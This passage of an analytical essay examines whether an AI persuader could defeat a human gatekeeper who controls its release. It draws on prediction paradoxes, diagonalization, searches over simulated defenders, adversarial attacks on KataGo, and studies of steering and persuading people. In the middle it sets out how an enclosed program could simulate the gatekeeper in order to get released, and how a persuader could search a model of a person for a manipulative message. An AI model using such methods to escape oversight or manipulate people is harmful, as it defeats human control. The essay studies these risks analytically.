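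A simple case shows how the second diagram could be right. Suppose each party can learn the other's result only by running the other's whole calculation and then taking one more step. If the predictor has *P* steps and the avoider has *A*, the predictor finishes when *P* ≥ *A* + 1 and the avoider finishes when *A* ≥ *P* + 1, so they can't both finish. For example, a predictor with 101 steps succeeds against an avoider with 100, but an avoider with 102 steps succeeds against that predictor.

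Any given avoider can therefore meet a predictor who finishes, and any given predictor can meet an avoider who finishes. Lewis and Richardson warn that "both can in principle do enough to finish" can mean either these two harmless claims or the Compatibility Premise. They reject the premise because it leads to Scriven's conclusion. If both parties finished, a faultless calculation from true information would give a false result.

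Scriven could instead suppose that the avoider can calculate without limit and postpones its choice until it has finished. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then be unlimited too, in which case neither would ever stop calculating. They don't accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

The time hierarchy theorem is a precise counterpart in computer science. It states that programs with more time can solve problems that no program can solve with substantially less. The usual proof constructs an avoider with a clock. The avoider runs any program that keeps to the shorter time limit and outputs the opposite answer, so no such program can compute what the avoider does.

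The theorem does not protect a defender from a faster opponent. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, notes that a single program can use about *n*^2.0001 steps to simulate any program that takes *n*² steps on an input of length *n*. Alice therefore needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* proves that every universal predictor is too slow to predict some of its own actions, so Bob may be unable to foresee his own choice even though Alice can.

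In the persuasion game, the persuader is the predictor and the gatekeeper would have to be the avoider. A person is unlikely to win this race against a much faster AI system. Aaronson is interested in whether physical limits on copying a brain might prevent Alice, the predictor, from getting the information about Bob in the first place.

### Announced predictions and sealed ones

Computing power stops mattering if the predictor has to reveal its prediction. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes a red light when fed the prediction "green" and a green light when fed "red". The box works even in a fully deterministic world. A predictor that must feed it a prediction can't succeed, because the box acts after the prediction arrives, and any calculation of what it will do has to include the prediction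 itself.

Anyone else can easily predict the box if they know what the predictor told it. This makes contrariness a poor defence against persuasion. Scriven offers to prove his freedom by turning his head left whenever someone announces that he will turn it right, and vice versa. A speaker can make anyone who reliably does this turn either way by announcing the opposite. A gatekeeper who always defies predictions would likewise open the gate on reading "You will keep this gate closed."

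An announced prediction can also come true because someone announced it. Scriven discusses a result by the economist Herbert Simon on election forecasts that allow for their own effect on voters. Suppose a candidate will get 42% of the vote plus 0.3 points for each point in the published forecast. A forecast of 60% then produces a vote of 42 + 18 = 60%, so the published forecast is correct. Scriven answers that voters may react abruptly when the predicted winner changes. If 55% of the electorate favour a candidate but 10% will desert if they hear the candidate will win, a forecast of victory leads to 45% and a forecast of defeat leads to 55%, so any public forecast of the winner is wrong.

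A persuader rarely needs to announce its prediction. Aaronson points out that Alice can put her prediction in a sealed envelope and let Bob open it after he has chosen. She could also send him a cryptographic commitment, a scrambled version of the prediction that he can't read until she gives him the key. Bob can't defy a prediction he hasn't seen, and he can check afterwards that Alice knew what he would choose. A persuader doesn't need the envelope either, because it can use a prediction without proving that it made one.

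The "paradox of predictability" is the puzzle of what would happen if a perfect predictor in a deterministic world met a device like Ismael's. Dorst observes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a contradiction arises only if the predictor makes a correct prediction about the device, the device receives that prediction as input, and the device works properly. A persuader that keeps its prediction to itself avoids the contradiction.

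There is less agreement on why the combination is impossible. Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that every such case stems from undecidability, which means that no general procedure can settle the question, as in Alan Turing's proof about which programs halt. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that everything remains decidable in some clear examples. The predictor may even have the correct answer stored in its memory, and that answer stays correct as long as the predictor doesn't reveal it. He adds that Gijsbers's example depends on rather artificial conditions and has little bearing on how people deal with one another. For a question about persuasion, Rummens seems to have the stronger argument, since a device as simple as Ismael's box already produces the paradox.

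Ismael argues instead that nothing inside the universe can know the universe's total state, so no part of it can predict everything, even if the laws are deterministic. There may always be some influence that has not arrived yet. But a persuader only has to predict one person's reply to a short message, and it could still succeed if small outside disturbances seldom change that reply. Dorst similarly argues that a device that tolerates small errors can be predictable to someone who measures it imperfectly. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and denies that the paradox implies anything about whether deterministic systems are predictable.

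Rummens notes that a predictor who uses a secret prediction has to interact with the person it concerns, who may discover it that way. A gatekeeper, for example, might notice that a message suits its weaknesses suspiciously well and guess that the persuader had tested it. But a full model of the gatekeeper includes this suspicion, so the persuader can see in the simulation which messages arouse it and send one that doesn't. To do better, the gatekeeper would have to work out what the persuader had computed, which leads back to the race that Lewis and Richardson described.

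### What the adversary must control

Legg's sequence and the trick with the fire both depend on two conditions:

- The adversary settles the facts after it has computed the response.
- Whatever the defender's response, the adversary can make it wrong.

The second condition has an exact form in mathematics. Yanofsky (2003), in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, shows that many diagonal arguments follow a single scheme, which he takes from the mathematician William Lawvere. The scheme uses a table with a row for each policy and a column for each case. It applies a rule to each response on the diagonal, where the first policy meets the first case, the second meets the second, and so on. If the rule changes every possible response, the result differs from every row somewhere, so no policy in the table produces it. If the rule leaves even one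 possible response unchanged, which is called a fixed point, the result may match an existing row, and the argument proves nothing. The election forecast of 60% is also a fixed point, because it remains correct after it is published.

Some real situations meet both conditions. For example, if a deterministic guard can watch only one of two doors, a burglar with a full model of the guard can always predict which door that will be and enter through the other.

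A judge who must convict or acquit has no safe option, because either verdict could be wrong. But whether the defendant committed the crime last year is already settled, and an adversary cannot change it after simulating the judge. The adversary may well deceive the judge with forged evidence or brilliant arguments, but diagonalization does not prove that the deception must succeed.

Suppose a rival can simulate a trader and push the price down after a purchase or up after a sale. If the trader can decline to trade without losing anything, the rival can't make that choice wrong.

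The gatekeeper has a safe action of this kind if its standard never counts a closed gate as a mistake. It can then always keep the gate closed and never be wrong, whatever the facts are. If its standard does count missed emergencies, an adversary who can light fires can make a closed gate wrong as well. Even then, the construction may not give the adversary what it wants. If the adversary lights a fire and the gate stays closed, the gatekeeper has made an error, but an adversary who wanted the gate open has gained nothing.

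Messages can sometimes meet the first condition without any later change to the world. Suppose a message contains an AI program and a request that the gatekeeper release it if it is harmless. The program first runs its own copy of the gatekeeper on the whole message. (A programmer can make a program reconstruct its own text, so this does not require an endless series of copies.) Once released, the program does harm if the copy opens the gate and nothing harmful if the copy keeps it closed. A deterministic gatekeeper that always reaches a decision is therefore wrong about this message whichever decision it makes. Turing's proof has the same structure. His program runs forever if a supposed test for halting predicts that it will halt, and halts if the test predicts that it will run forever.

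The gatekeeper might try to escape the diagonalization argument by running the enclosed program to see what it does. Whether this works depends on how much time the program has. If the program has enough time to simulate the gatekeeper's whole decision, the gatekeeper must decide before it has seen the program's final behaviour. If the gatekeeper limits the program to less time than that decision takes, the program can't complete the simulation, and the gatekeeper can run the program to the end before deciding.

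This is the closest diagonalization comes to a message that is certain to defeat the gatekeeper, but the gatekeeper can still choose between two kinds of error. If it keeps the gate closed whenever it can't tell whether a program is harmless, it errs by keeping a harmless program in. Using the harms from the earlier comparison, the program can then force a loss of 1 but not a loss of 50. The trick therefore mainly threatens gatekeepers for which refusing when in doubt would be too harmful.

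In most persuasion, the facts at issue don't depend on the listener's decision. A persuader can choose which argument to send, but it can't make a valid argument invalid after seeing the response, or change whether someone signed an order yesterday. It can get the gate opened wrongly only if some message would already lead this gatekeeper to open it without good reason. Diagonalization does not prove that such a message exists, so the persuader has to search for one.

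## Finding a defeating input by searching a simulation

An adversary with a model of the defender can look for a defeating input in private. The attack has three steps:

1. Build a model that predicts the defender's response to any input.
2. Try inputs on the model until one produces the response the adversary wants.
3. Send that input to the real defender.

The gatekeeper sees only the message that the adversary finally sends. Without a model, the adversary would have to test messages on the gatekeeper, who would see every failure and probably stop reading long before one worked.

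### How many trials a search needs

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all possible messages would get the gate opened wrongly, and that the adversary tries messages at random. Each one fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* independent trials all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of finding at least one message that works is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*N* is close to e^(−*pN*), which falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3. If one message in a million works, the adversary needs about 3 million simulated trials for a 95% chance of finding one. At one second per trial, this takes one computer 35 days, or a thousand computers 50 minutes. An adversary who sent one random message without testing it would have a one-in-a-million chance of success.

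The number of trials is proportional to 1/*p*, so a success rate of one in a billion requires 3 billion trials. If *p* is zero, the search will never succeed. The geometric theorems give some reason to expect errors close to ordinary inputs, but defeating inputs may be so rare or well hidden that no practical search would find one.

A guided search can need far fewer trials than a random one. Suppose a message has ten parts, such as the greeting, the sender's claimed identity and the reason for urgency, and each part has ten possible versions. If only one of the 10 billion combinations works, a random search needs about 30 billion trials for a 95% chance of finding it. An adversary with a full model can also see how inclined the gatekeeper is to open the gate after each trial. If the right version of each part raises this inclination regardless of the other parts, the adversary can choose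 the parts one at a time, in at most 100 trials.

This advantage disappears if the gatekeeper's inclination doesn't change until all ten parts are right. Describing persuasion as an optimization problem assumes that some arguments come measurably closer to working than others. This is plausible for many human decisions, but a gatekeeper who only checks a password doesn't reveal which wrong guesses are closer.

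If the defender is deterministic, a message that works in an exact simulation will also work on the real defender, provided the simulation matches the gatekeeper's state when the message arrives. An unexpected phone call beforehand could change that state and make the attack fail. If the defender is randomized, a message that opens the gate in 300 of 1,000 simulated runs will work about 30% of the time, and the adversary can keep searching for one with better odds.

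### Steering people's choices with a fitted model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, carried out all three steps on human participants. They built the model by training a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on the choices people made in a task under ordinary conditions. The network took a person's last choice, the reward for it and what was now on the screen, and gave a probability for each possible next choice.

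They then froze the network and trained a second program, the adversary, against it by trial and error. The adversary controlled the rewards or the images in the task and scored points when the simulated person behaved as intended. Training it on real people would have been far too slow. The researchers then tested the adversary on new participants recruited online. In two of the three tasks, the network also received each participant's choices during the session so that the adversary could respond to that person's history.

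In the bandit task, participants choose between two squares 100 times, and after each choice they see whether it earned them a cent. The adversary's goal is to make them choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it decides which squares carry a reward, but it must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session. The network learned from 484 people and, according to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, had only ten units. In simulation, the adversary got the target chosen 76.4% of the time. The 157 new people who faced it chose the target 70% of the time, against a baseline of 50%.

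Simulated games show how the adversary did this. It rewarded the target square steadily at first, then only occasionally, to save rewards for later. It placed the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so the person never saw most of them. As in the trick with the fire, the adversary could arrange the facts to suit the response it predicted, which a persuader usually can't do.

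In the go/no-go task, participants press a key when they see a common symbol and must hold back when they see a rare one, which appears on 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it couldn't see the participant's responses. It had learned from a model of 770 people who saw the symbols in random order. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake, but it still spread them out, since a cluster of them would have kept people alert. Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, although the adversary had little control and no feedback.

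The third task is a trust game of ten rounds. In each round an investor receives 20 units of money and may hand over any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to a trustee, who can return as much or as little as it likes. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a model to 232 people who had received random repayments, and used it to train two adversaries with different objectives:

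- One tried to earn as much as possible. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than either random repayment or the other adversary. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.
- The other tried to make both players' total earnings equal. Against 155 people, it left a significantly smaller gap than random repayment did.

The same method can therefore steer people towards a fair outcome or an exploitative one.

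In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) give some evidence that preferring one of two equally rewarded squares is a mistake by the participants' own standard. They entered a competition in which 3,521 people did the bandit task, each facing one of the submitted algorithms. Among people who faced theirs, those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, while the rest won 24.6. The participants were trying to collect as many rewards as they could, so the bias worked against their goal, though it cost them only a few cents.

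Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered an algorithm based on a guess that people like regular patterns, not on a fitted model. It rewarded the target at slowly lengthening intervals and broke off the pattern whenever someone tried the other option. Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure that Dezfouli and colleagues reached with a neural network and a trained adversary. The two results come from different groups of participants, so the comparison is rough, but the guess seems to have worked about as well as a search.

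Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their algorithm beat all the others in the competition. But *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by the competition's organizers, reports that the most successful approach was to design rewards with a quantitative model. These claims are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different sets of entries. For example, one might cover only the reward schedules that were fixed in advance.

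*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how such an adversary changes the person's state. The researchers fitted networks with only four hidden units to behaviour in a bandit task and a go/no-go task, then looked for each network's fixed points, the preferences at which it settles if the same event keeps happening. In the bandit task, the fixed point after repeated unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale when an adversary controlled the rewards. This corresponds to a rise from 44% to 75% in the chance of choosing an option that is never rewarded.

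George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of a person's decisions rather than manipulating each choice separately. This conclusion calls for some caution because the fixed points belong to the fitted networks, and a network fitted to unusual rewards might have different fixed points even if people decide in the same way as before. They also found that a person's fixed points before the attack predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of people who resisted started out nearly indifferent between the options. The paper proposes using these measurements to detect manipulation, but an adversary could also use them to choose its victims.

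In all these experiments, the adversaries changed how often participants made certain low-stakes choices. None of them had to find a message that would lead a careful person to make one important decision wrongly.

### Attacks on frozen Go programs

An adversary can get much closer to a full model when the defender is a program it can copy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its weights. It learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it used the same copy to predict KataGo's replies when planning moves.

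Wang and colleagues knew in advance that KataGo must have weaknesses, because no computer can play Go perfectly, but they didn't know whether a search could find them. As far as they could tell, no one had exploited the weaknesses they found, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

Their earliest successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% of the computing power used for KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

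They ran the attack again on the patched version and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against a patched KataGo that made 4,096 search steps per move, which they estimate is enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When they gave the unpatched program ten million steps per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

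This adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only because it has learned KataGo's particular mistakes, so great skill in ordinary games does not protect a defender from a search. The search used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, which was more than the search that produced the passing trick used.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the new versions. After further training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 steps per move.

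Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows how often the adversary they trained against each defended program won when that program made 65,536 search steps per move.

| Defence | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training the defender and the adversary | 42% |
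| A different kind of neural network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

After the nine rounds of training, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But an adversary from outside the series won 81% of its games against the same defender at 512 steps per move, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Most of the new attacks still used a ring of stones, with differences that human players find subtle and no harder to deal with. One quite different attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

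The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096, and more training did not help it. In the nine-round procedure, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. A defender who could keep patching would therefore need less computing power than the attacker, but a fixed defender has to stop patching, and the adversary can then search the final version indefinitely. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attackers who adapt to a defence also defeat most published defences of language models.

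Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility of a robust Go program. They suggest training against many more attacks, or updating the defender while adversaries are still learning to exploit it, so that the adversary's copy goes out of date. Every defended program they tried had a weakness that a search could find with a moderate amount of computation. This shows that patching known failures is not enough, but they tested only some of the possible policies, so it can't show that all of them have such a weakness.

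### What an inexact model costs the adversary

Searching an inexact model is risky because the search may find one of the model's own mistakes. Suppose that one message in a million would really open the gate, and that the adversary's model recognizes all such messages. The model also wrongly predicts success for one in 10,000 of the others, so it is right 99.99% of the time. Out of a million random messages, it will then pick about 101, of which only one works. The chosen message has about a 1% chance of succeeding. In general, if the model gives false alarms at a rate *e*, the chance is about

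*p* / (*p* + *e*),

so the adversary needs a false-alarm rate below *p* to have better than even odds. Sending several of the chosen messages improves its chances, but each failure may put the gatekeeper on guard.

A guided search can make this worse by moving towards inputs unlike any the model has learned from. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may push their fitted network into situations absent from the ordinary data, where its predictions are likely to be poor. They kept their networks small to reduce the problem.

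They also measured what happens when an adversary plans with the wrong model. In one version of the bandit task, the defender was a Q-learner, a simple program that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and tends to choose the option with the higher estimate. The researchers trained one adversary on a network fitted to Q-learners and another on the network fitted to people, then tested each against the other's target. All the figures below, including those for people, come from simulations.

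| Adversary trained to exploit | Network fitted to people | Network fitted to Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

The swap removed about 70% to 80% of the adversary's advantage over the 50% baseline. Both adversaries had mastered the same task under the same rules, so most of their success depended on how a particular kind of learner responds.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, the article that announced the competition, found the same effect in their own simulations. There are about 6 × 10^46 ways to place 25 rewards on each option over 100 trials, so a designer can't try them all and needs a model to guide the search. A fixed schedule designed for a Q-learner got it to choose the target 64% of the time. One designed for CATIE, a different model of human choice, reached only 53%, which was worse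 than the 55% they got by simply putting all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last. Schedules that adapted to each choice reached 70% with the right model and 52% with the wrong one.

There is less evidence from real people. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked with small human teams for ten rounds without attacking them, then tried to damage their decisions for 15 more. It planned its attacks using a model learned from data for 13 teams and a model based on cognitive psychology for the other 12. Both groups scored lower than expected from their first ten rounds, but the drop was statistically significant only for the learned model, which also did significantly more damage than the psychological one. A 2026 version by Musaffar and colleagues describes the psychological model as not lagging "too far behind". With only 25 teams, the size of the difference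 is very uncertain.

The Go experiments suggest that an inexact model hurts an adversary less when the defender's weakness is broad. When Wang and colleagues set KataGo to search eight steps per move, the adversary that wins by inducing it to pass won 88% of games if it simulated this search exactly, but only 15% if it modeled KataGo as not searching. The adversary that uses the ring attack also modeled KataGo as not searching, but simulating the search exactly did not improve its results against opponents searching up to 128 steps per move. If many different lines of play lead to a captured ring, an adversary can mispredict some of KataGo's moves and still succeed.

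Without further training, the ring adversary also won 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but surprising for a player that loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more of the best programs.

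The adversary had learned a way of playing that depended on KataGo's replies, whereas the human understood the weakness and could adjust to a new opponent. A persuader might likewise study people it can model well, find a weakness that many people share, and use it on a gatekeeper it knows only roughly. An exact simulation of that gatekeeper would help the persuader less if people's weaknesses are mostly shared, like the ring, than if they are mostly peculiar to each person.

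## How accurately people can be modelled today

Nobody can copy a person the way Wang and colleagues copied KataGo. A persuader who wants to search a simulated person for weaknesses has to use a substitute, such as an artificial neural network that processes images roughly as people do, or a language model that imitates a person's answers. So far these substitutes capture a fair amount about people in general but very little about any particular person. AI systems have still become highly persuasive, mostly without having much information about the person they are talking to.

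### Images computed on networks and shown to people

The usual way of making an adversarial image requires a network's exact parameters, which nobody has for a brain. But an image that fools several networks often fools another one the attacker has never seen. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such images also fool people. They put a layer in front of each of ten networks to blur images roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs so that the networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. The 38 participants saw each image for about 70 milliseconds and were asked to choose between the two classes.

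The researchers added two controls to test whether altered images caused mistakes simply because they looked worse. In the first, they turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its size and texture but removed nearly all of its effect on networks. People made more mistakes on the true adversarial images than on these. In the second, neither available answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. More than half the time, they chose the class that the image had been altered towards.

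The effect was much smaller on people than on machines. The images fooled two networks that weren't used to make them between 57% and 89% of the time. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimates that adversarial images raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. Its experiment had the same number of participants, classes and size of alteration as the one from 2018, so the paper may be a new analysis of the same data.

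They also ran three experiments with no time limit and much fainter alterations, each on nearly 400 people. Participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. In one experiment with the faintest alteration (at most 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255), people picked the version the networks favoured 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time. Relative to the 50% expected from guessing, the effect on the network was about 18 times as large.

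The comparison task is designed to detect a faint influence, because the photograph's real content doesn't favour either answer. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them what a single image showed, even with alterations eight times as strong. A small bias could matter to someone who shows an image to millions of people, but it would rarely change what one careful gatekeeper sees.

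The effect may be weak because human vision is robust or because the networks are poor models of it, and there is some evidence for the second explanation. When people compared alterations computed on two kinds of network, they preferred those from a vision transformer 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. People rely on shape, and the transformer did so more than the other network. Veerabadran and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a network to match the responses of face-selective cells in monkeys' brains and used it to alter pictures of faces. Monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, although the alterations were easy to see. Nobody has yet computed an attack on an accurate model of one person's vision, so the small effects measured so far don't set an upper limit on what such an attack could do.

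### Digital twins and the average person

In this research, a digital twin is usually a language model given one person's answers to many questions and used to predict how that person would answer new ones. The Twin-2K-500 data set contains answers from 2,058 people in the United States to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic choices. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from it reach an accuracy of about 0.72, which is 0.88 of the consistency people show when they answer the same questions twice. This implies that people's own consistency is about 0.82.

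A model can predict people's answers accurately on average without capturing how individuals differ. Suppose people rate how much they like holidays, chocolate, parking fines and toothache. A program that always answers "a lot, a lot, not at all, not at all" will match nearly everyone quite well, but it can't tell any two people apart.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses a stricter measure. For each question, it calculates whether people whose twins give higher answers also give higher answers themselves. The correlation is comparable to that between height and intelligence, which researchers usually put at about 0.2. Simulations with less detailed personas reached 0.145, and those with an empty persona 0.080. Detailed personal information therefore helped, but the twins were still poor at distinguishing people.

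Other results are less encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* cites tests on Psych-201, a set of psychological experiments, in which giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals. The further training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant also made its behaviour less like people's. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) likewise concludes that more detailed personas do not produce accurate models of individuals.

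A model of the average person may be enough for a persuader who wants to exploit a weakness that most people share. It is of little use for finding the rare message that would work on one gatekeeper, because the messages it wrongly flags as effective would probably far outnumber those that work. The twin studies also test predictions of answers to ordinary survey questions, whereas the persuader is looking for messages with extraordinary effects, about which a model has the least data.

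### Simulating how a belief moves

A persuader needs to predict how a person's answer will change during an argument, which is harder than predicting the answer itself. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured these changes. GPT-5 argued against people's initial views on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and they rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. About half of them hardly changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early in the conversation, then partly reversed the change.

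The researchers then replaced the people with three simulators:

- A language model with an ordinary prompt to play the person.
- The same kind of model with a description of how the person's beliefs depend on one another.
- A Bayesian network, which stores a probability for each of several related beliefs. For each message, a language model lists the claims it contains, the network adjusts the beliefs they bear on, and a language model writes the reply.

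Another language model rated how human each conversation looked, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0 and the Bayesian simulator 81.3, but the plainly prompted model scored only 64.7. Describing the structure of beliefs in the prompt did not help (64.2). Because these scores are a language model's ratings of how human the conversations looked, they are weak evidence that the Bayesian simulator is accurate.

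A more informative test used a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". Both prompted simulators moved further under this repetition than under GPT-5's arguments. In one case about internet censorship, repetition moved the plain simulator's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03. When the researchers ranked six persuaders by their effect on each simulator, the repeating persuader came second on the plain simulator and last on the Bayesian one. An adversary who used the plain simulator to search for persuasive tactics might conclude that repetition works better than the arguments of most leading AI systems, and would probably do badly against a real person.

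Moore and colleagues also tested how well the simulators predict specific people. For one claim, they recorded the related beliefs of 76 participants before and after the conversation, then started each simulator with a participant's initial beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian simulator and 0.145 for each of the other two. Predicting a participant's final beliefs from those of another person who had started with similar beliefs gave an error of 0.151, only slightly worse than the simulators. The researchers treat this as a pilot result because the differences and the sample are small.

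Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, try to make simulated people more varied by giving them explicit rules for changing their minds. One rule, Grether's α-β model, adds two personal parameters to Bayes' rule. For a question with two possible answers, it can be written as

odds after = (strength of evidence)^β × (odds before)^α.

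The strength of testimony is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. A perfect Bayesian has α = β = 1. A β below 1 means the person reacts too little to evidence, and an α below 1 means they give too little weight to their prior beliefs.

Suppose a judge starts with a 20% belief in guilt, which is odds of 1 to 4, and hears testimony of strength 8.

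| Judge | Belief in guilt afterwards | Strength needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (α = 1, β = 1) | 67% | 4 |
| Reacts too little to evidence (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 41% | 16 |
| Neglects earlier beliefs (α = 0.5, β = 1) | 80% | 2 |

A persuader could work out how much evidence to present to a particular judge if it could estimate these two numbers for that judge and knew how strong each piece of testimony seemed to them.

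Cheng and colleagues built persuasion games from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A prosecutor presents evidence in stages, and a language model playing the court follows a specified rule. Large models could follow the rules from a prompt, but small ones needed extra training, which reduced their errors by 26.5% on parameter values not used in training. Small models trained to persuade a variety of simulated judges later changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on Bayesian judges, even when the listener was another language model, GPT-5-mini. The simulations matched the equations in these tests, but checking whether an equation matches a particular person requires measuring that person's beliefs.

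### What personal data add to persuasion

If knowledge of the listener were the main source of persuasive power, personal data should make AI systems much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement before and after on a 100-point scale. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways:

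- They put the participant's initial rating, and the reasons the participant gave for it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with such ratings and reasons and nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party.
- They used the same information to train a second model that chose the most promising replies.

On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Conversation had a much larger effect. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, and one with GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points (52%) more persuasive. Some of this gain may come from learning about the listener, since a conversation lets the AI answer the person's objections. But a conversation also gives the AI room to say more,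 and supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies.

These experiments also included a small version of the search over a simulation. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for open-source models and 0.63 points for commercial ones. One small open-source model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

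The predicting model had learned mostly what works on people in general, and adding personal information barely improved it. Choosing among a dozen similar replies is a tiny search compared with the millions of trials an adversary could run on a good simulation. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing among replies written with different strategies would work better. The experiment shows that searching even a rough model of people can help, but it doesn't measure how much more a long search of an accurate model would add.

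### Persuasive skill without a model of the listener

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the gap was 4.1 points.

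The AI lost its entire lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages of similar length at a similar speed. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restrictions also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the study's human and AI groups, the average number of such claims predicted persuasiveness very well. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from the volume of information it gave, and there is no sign that it required an unusually good picture of the listener.

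Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. This is probably the study's most worrying finding for a gatekeeper who means to open only for good reasons, since a persuader could succeed with claims that the gatekeeper doesn't realise are false.

After the conversation, 52% of those who initially opposed the AI's position still did not support it. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment on charity, the AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading offers limited protection when a decision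 can't be undone, such as a gatekeeper's decision to open the gate. However, nobody in these trials had a strong reason to refuse, and shifting a political opinion by 13 points is far from controlling a decision that someone is determined to get right.

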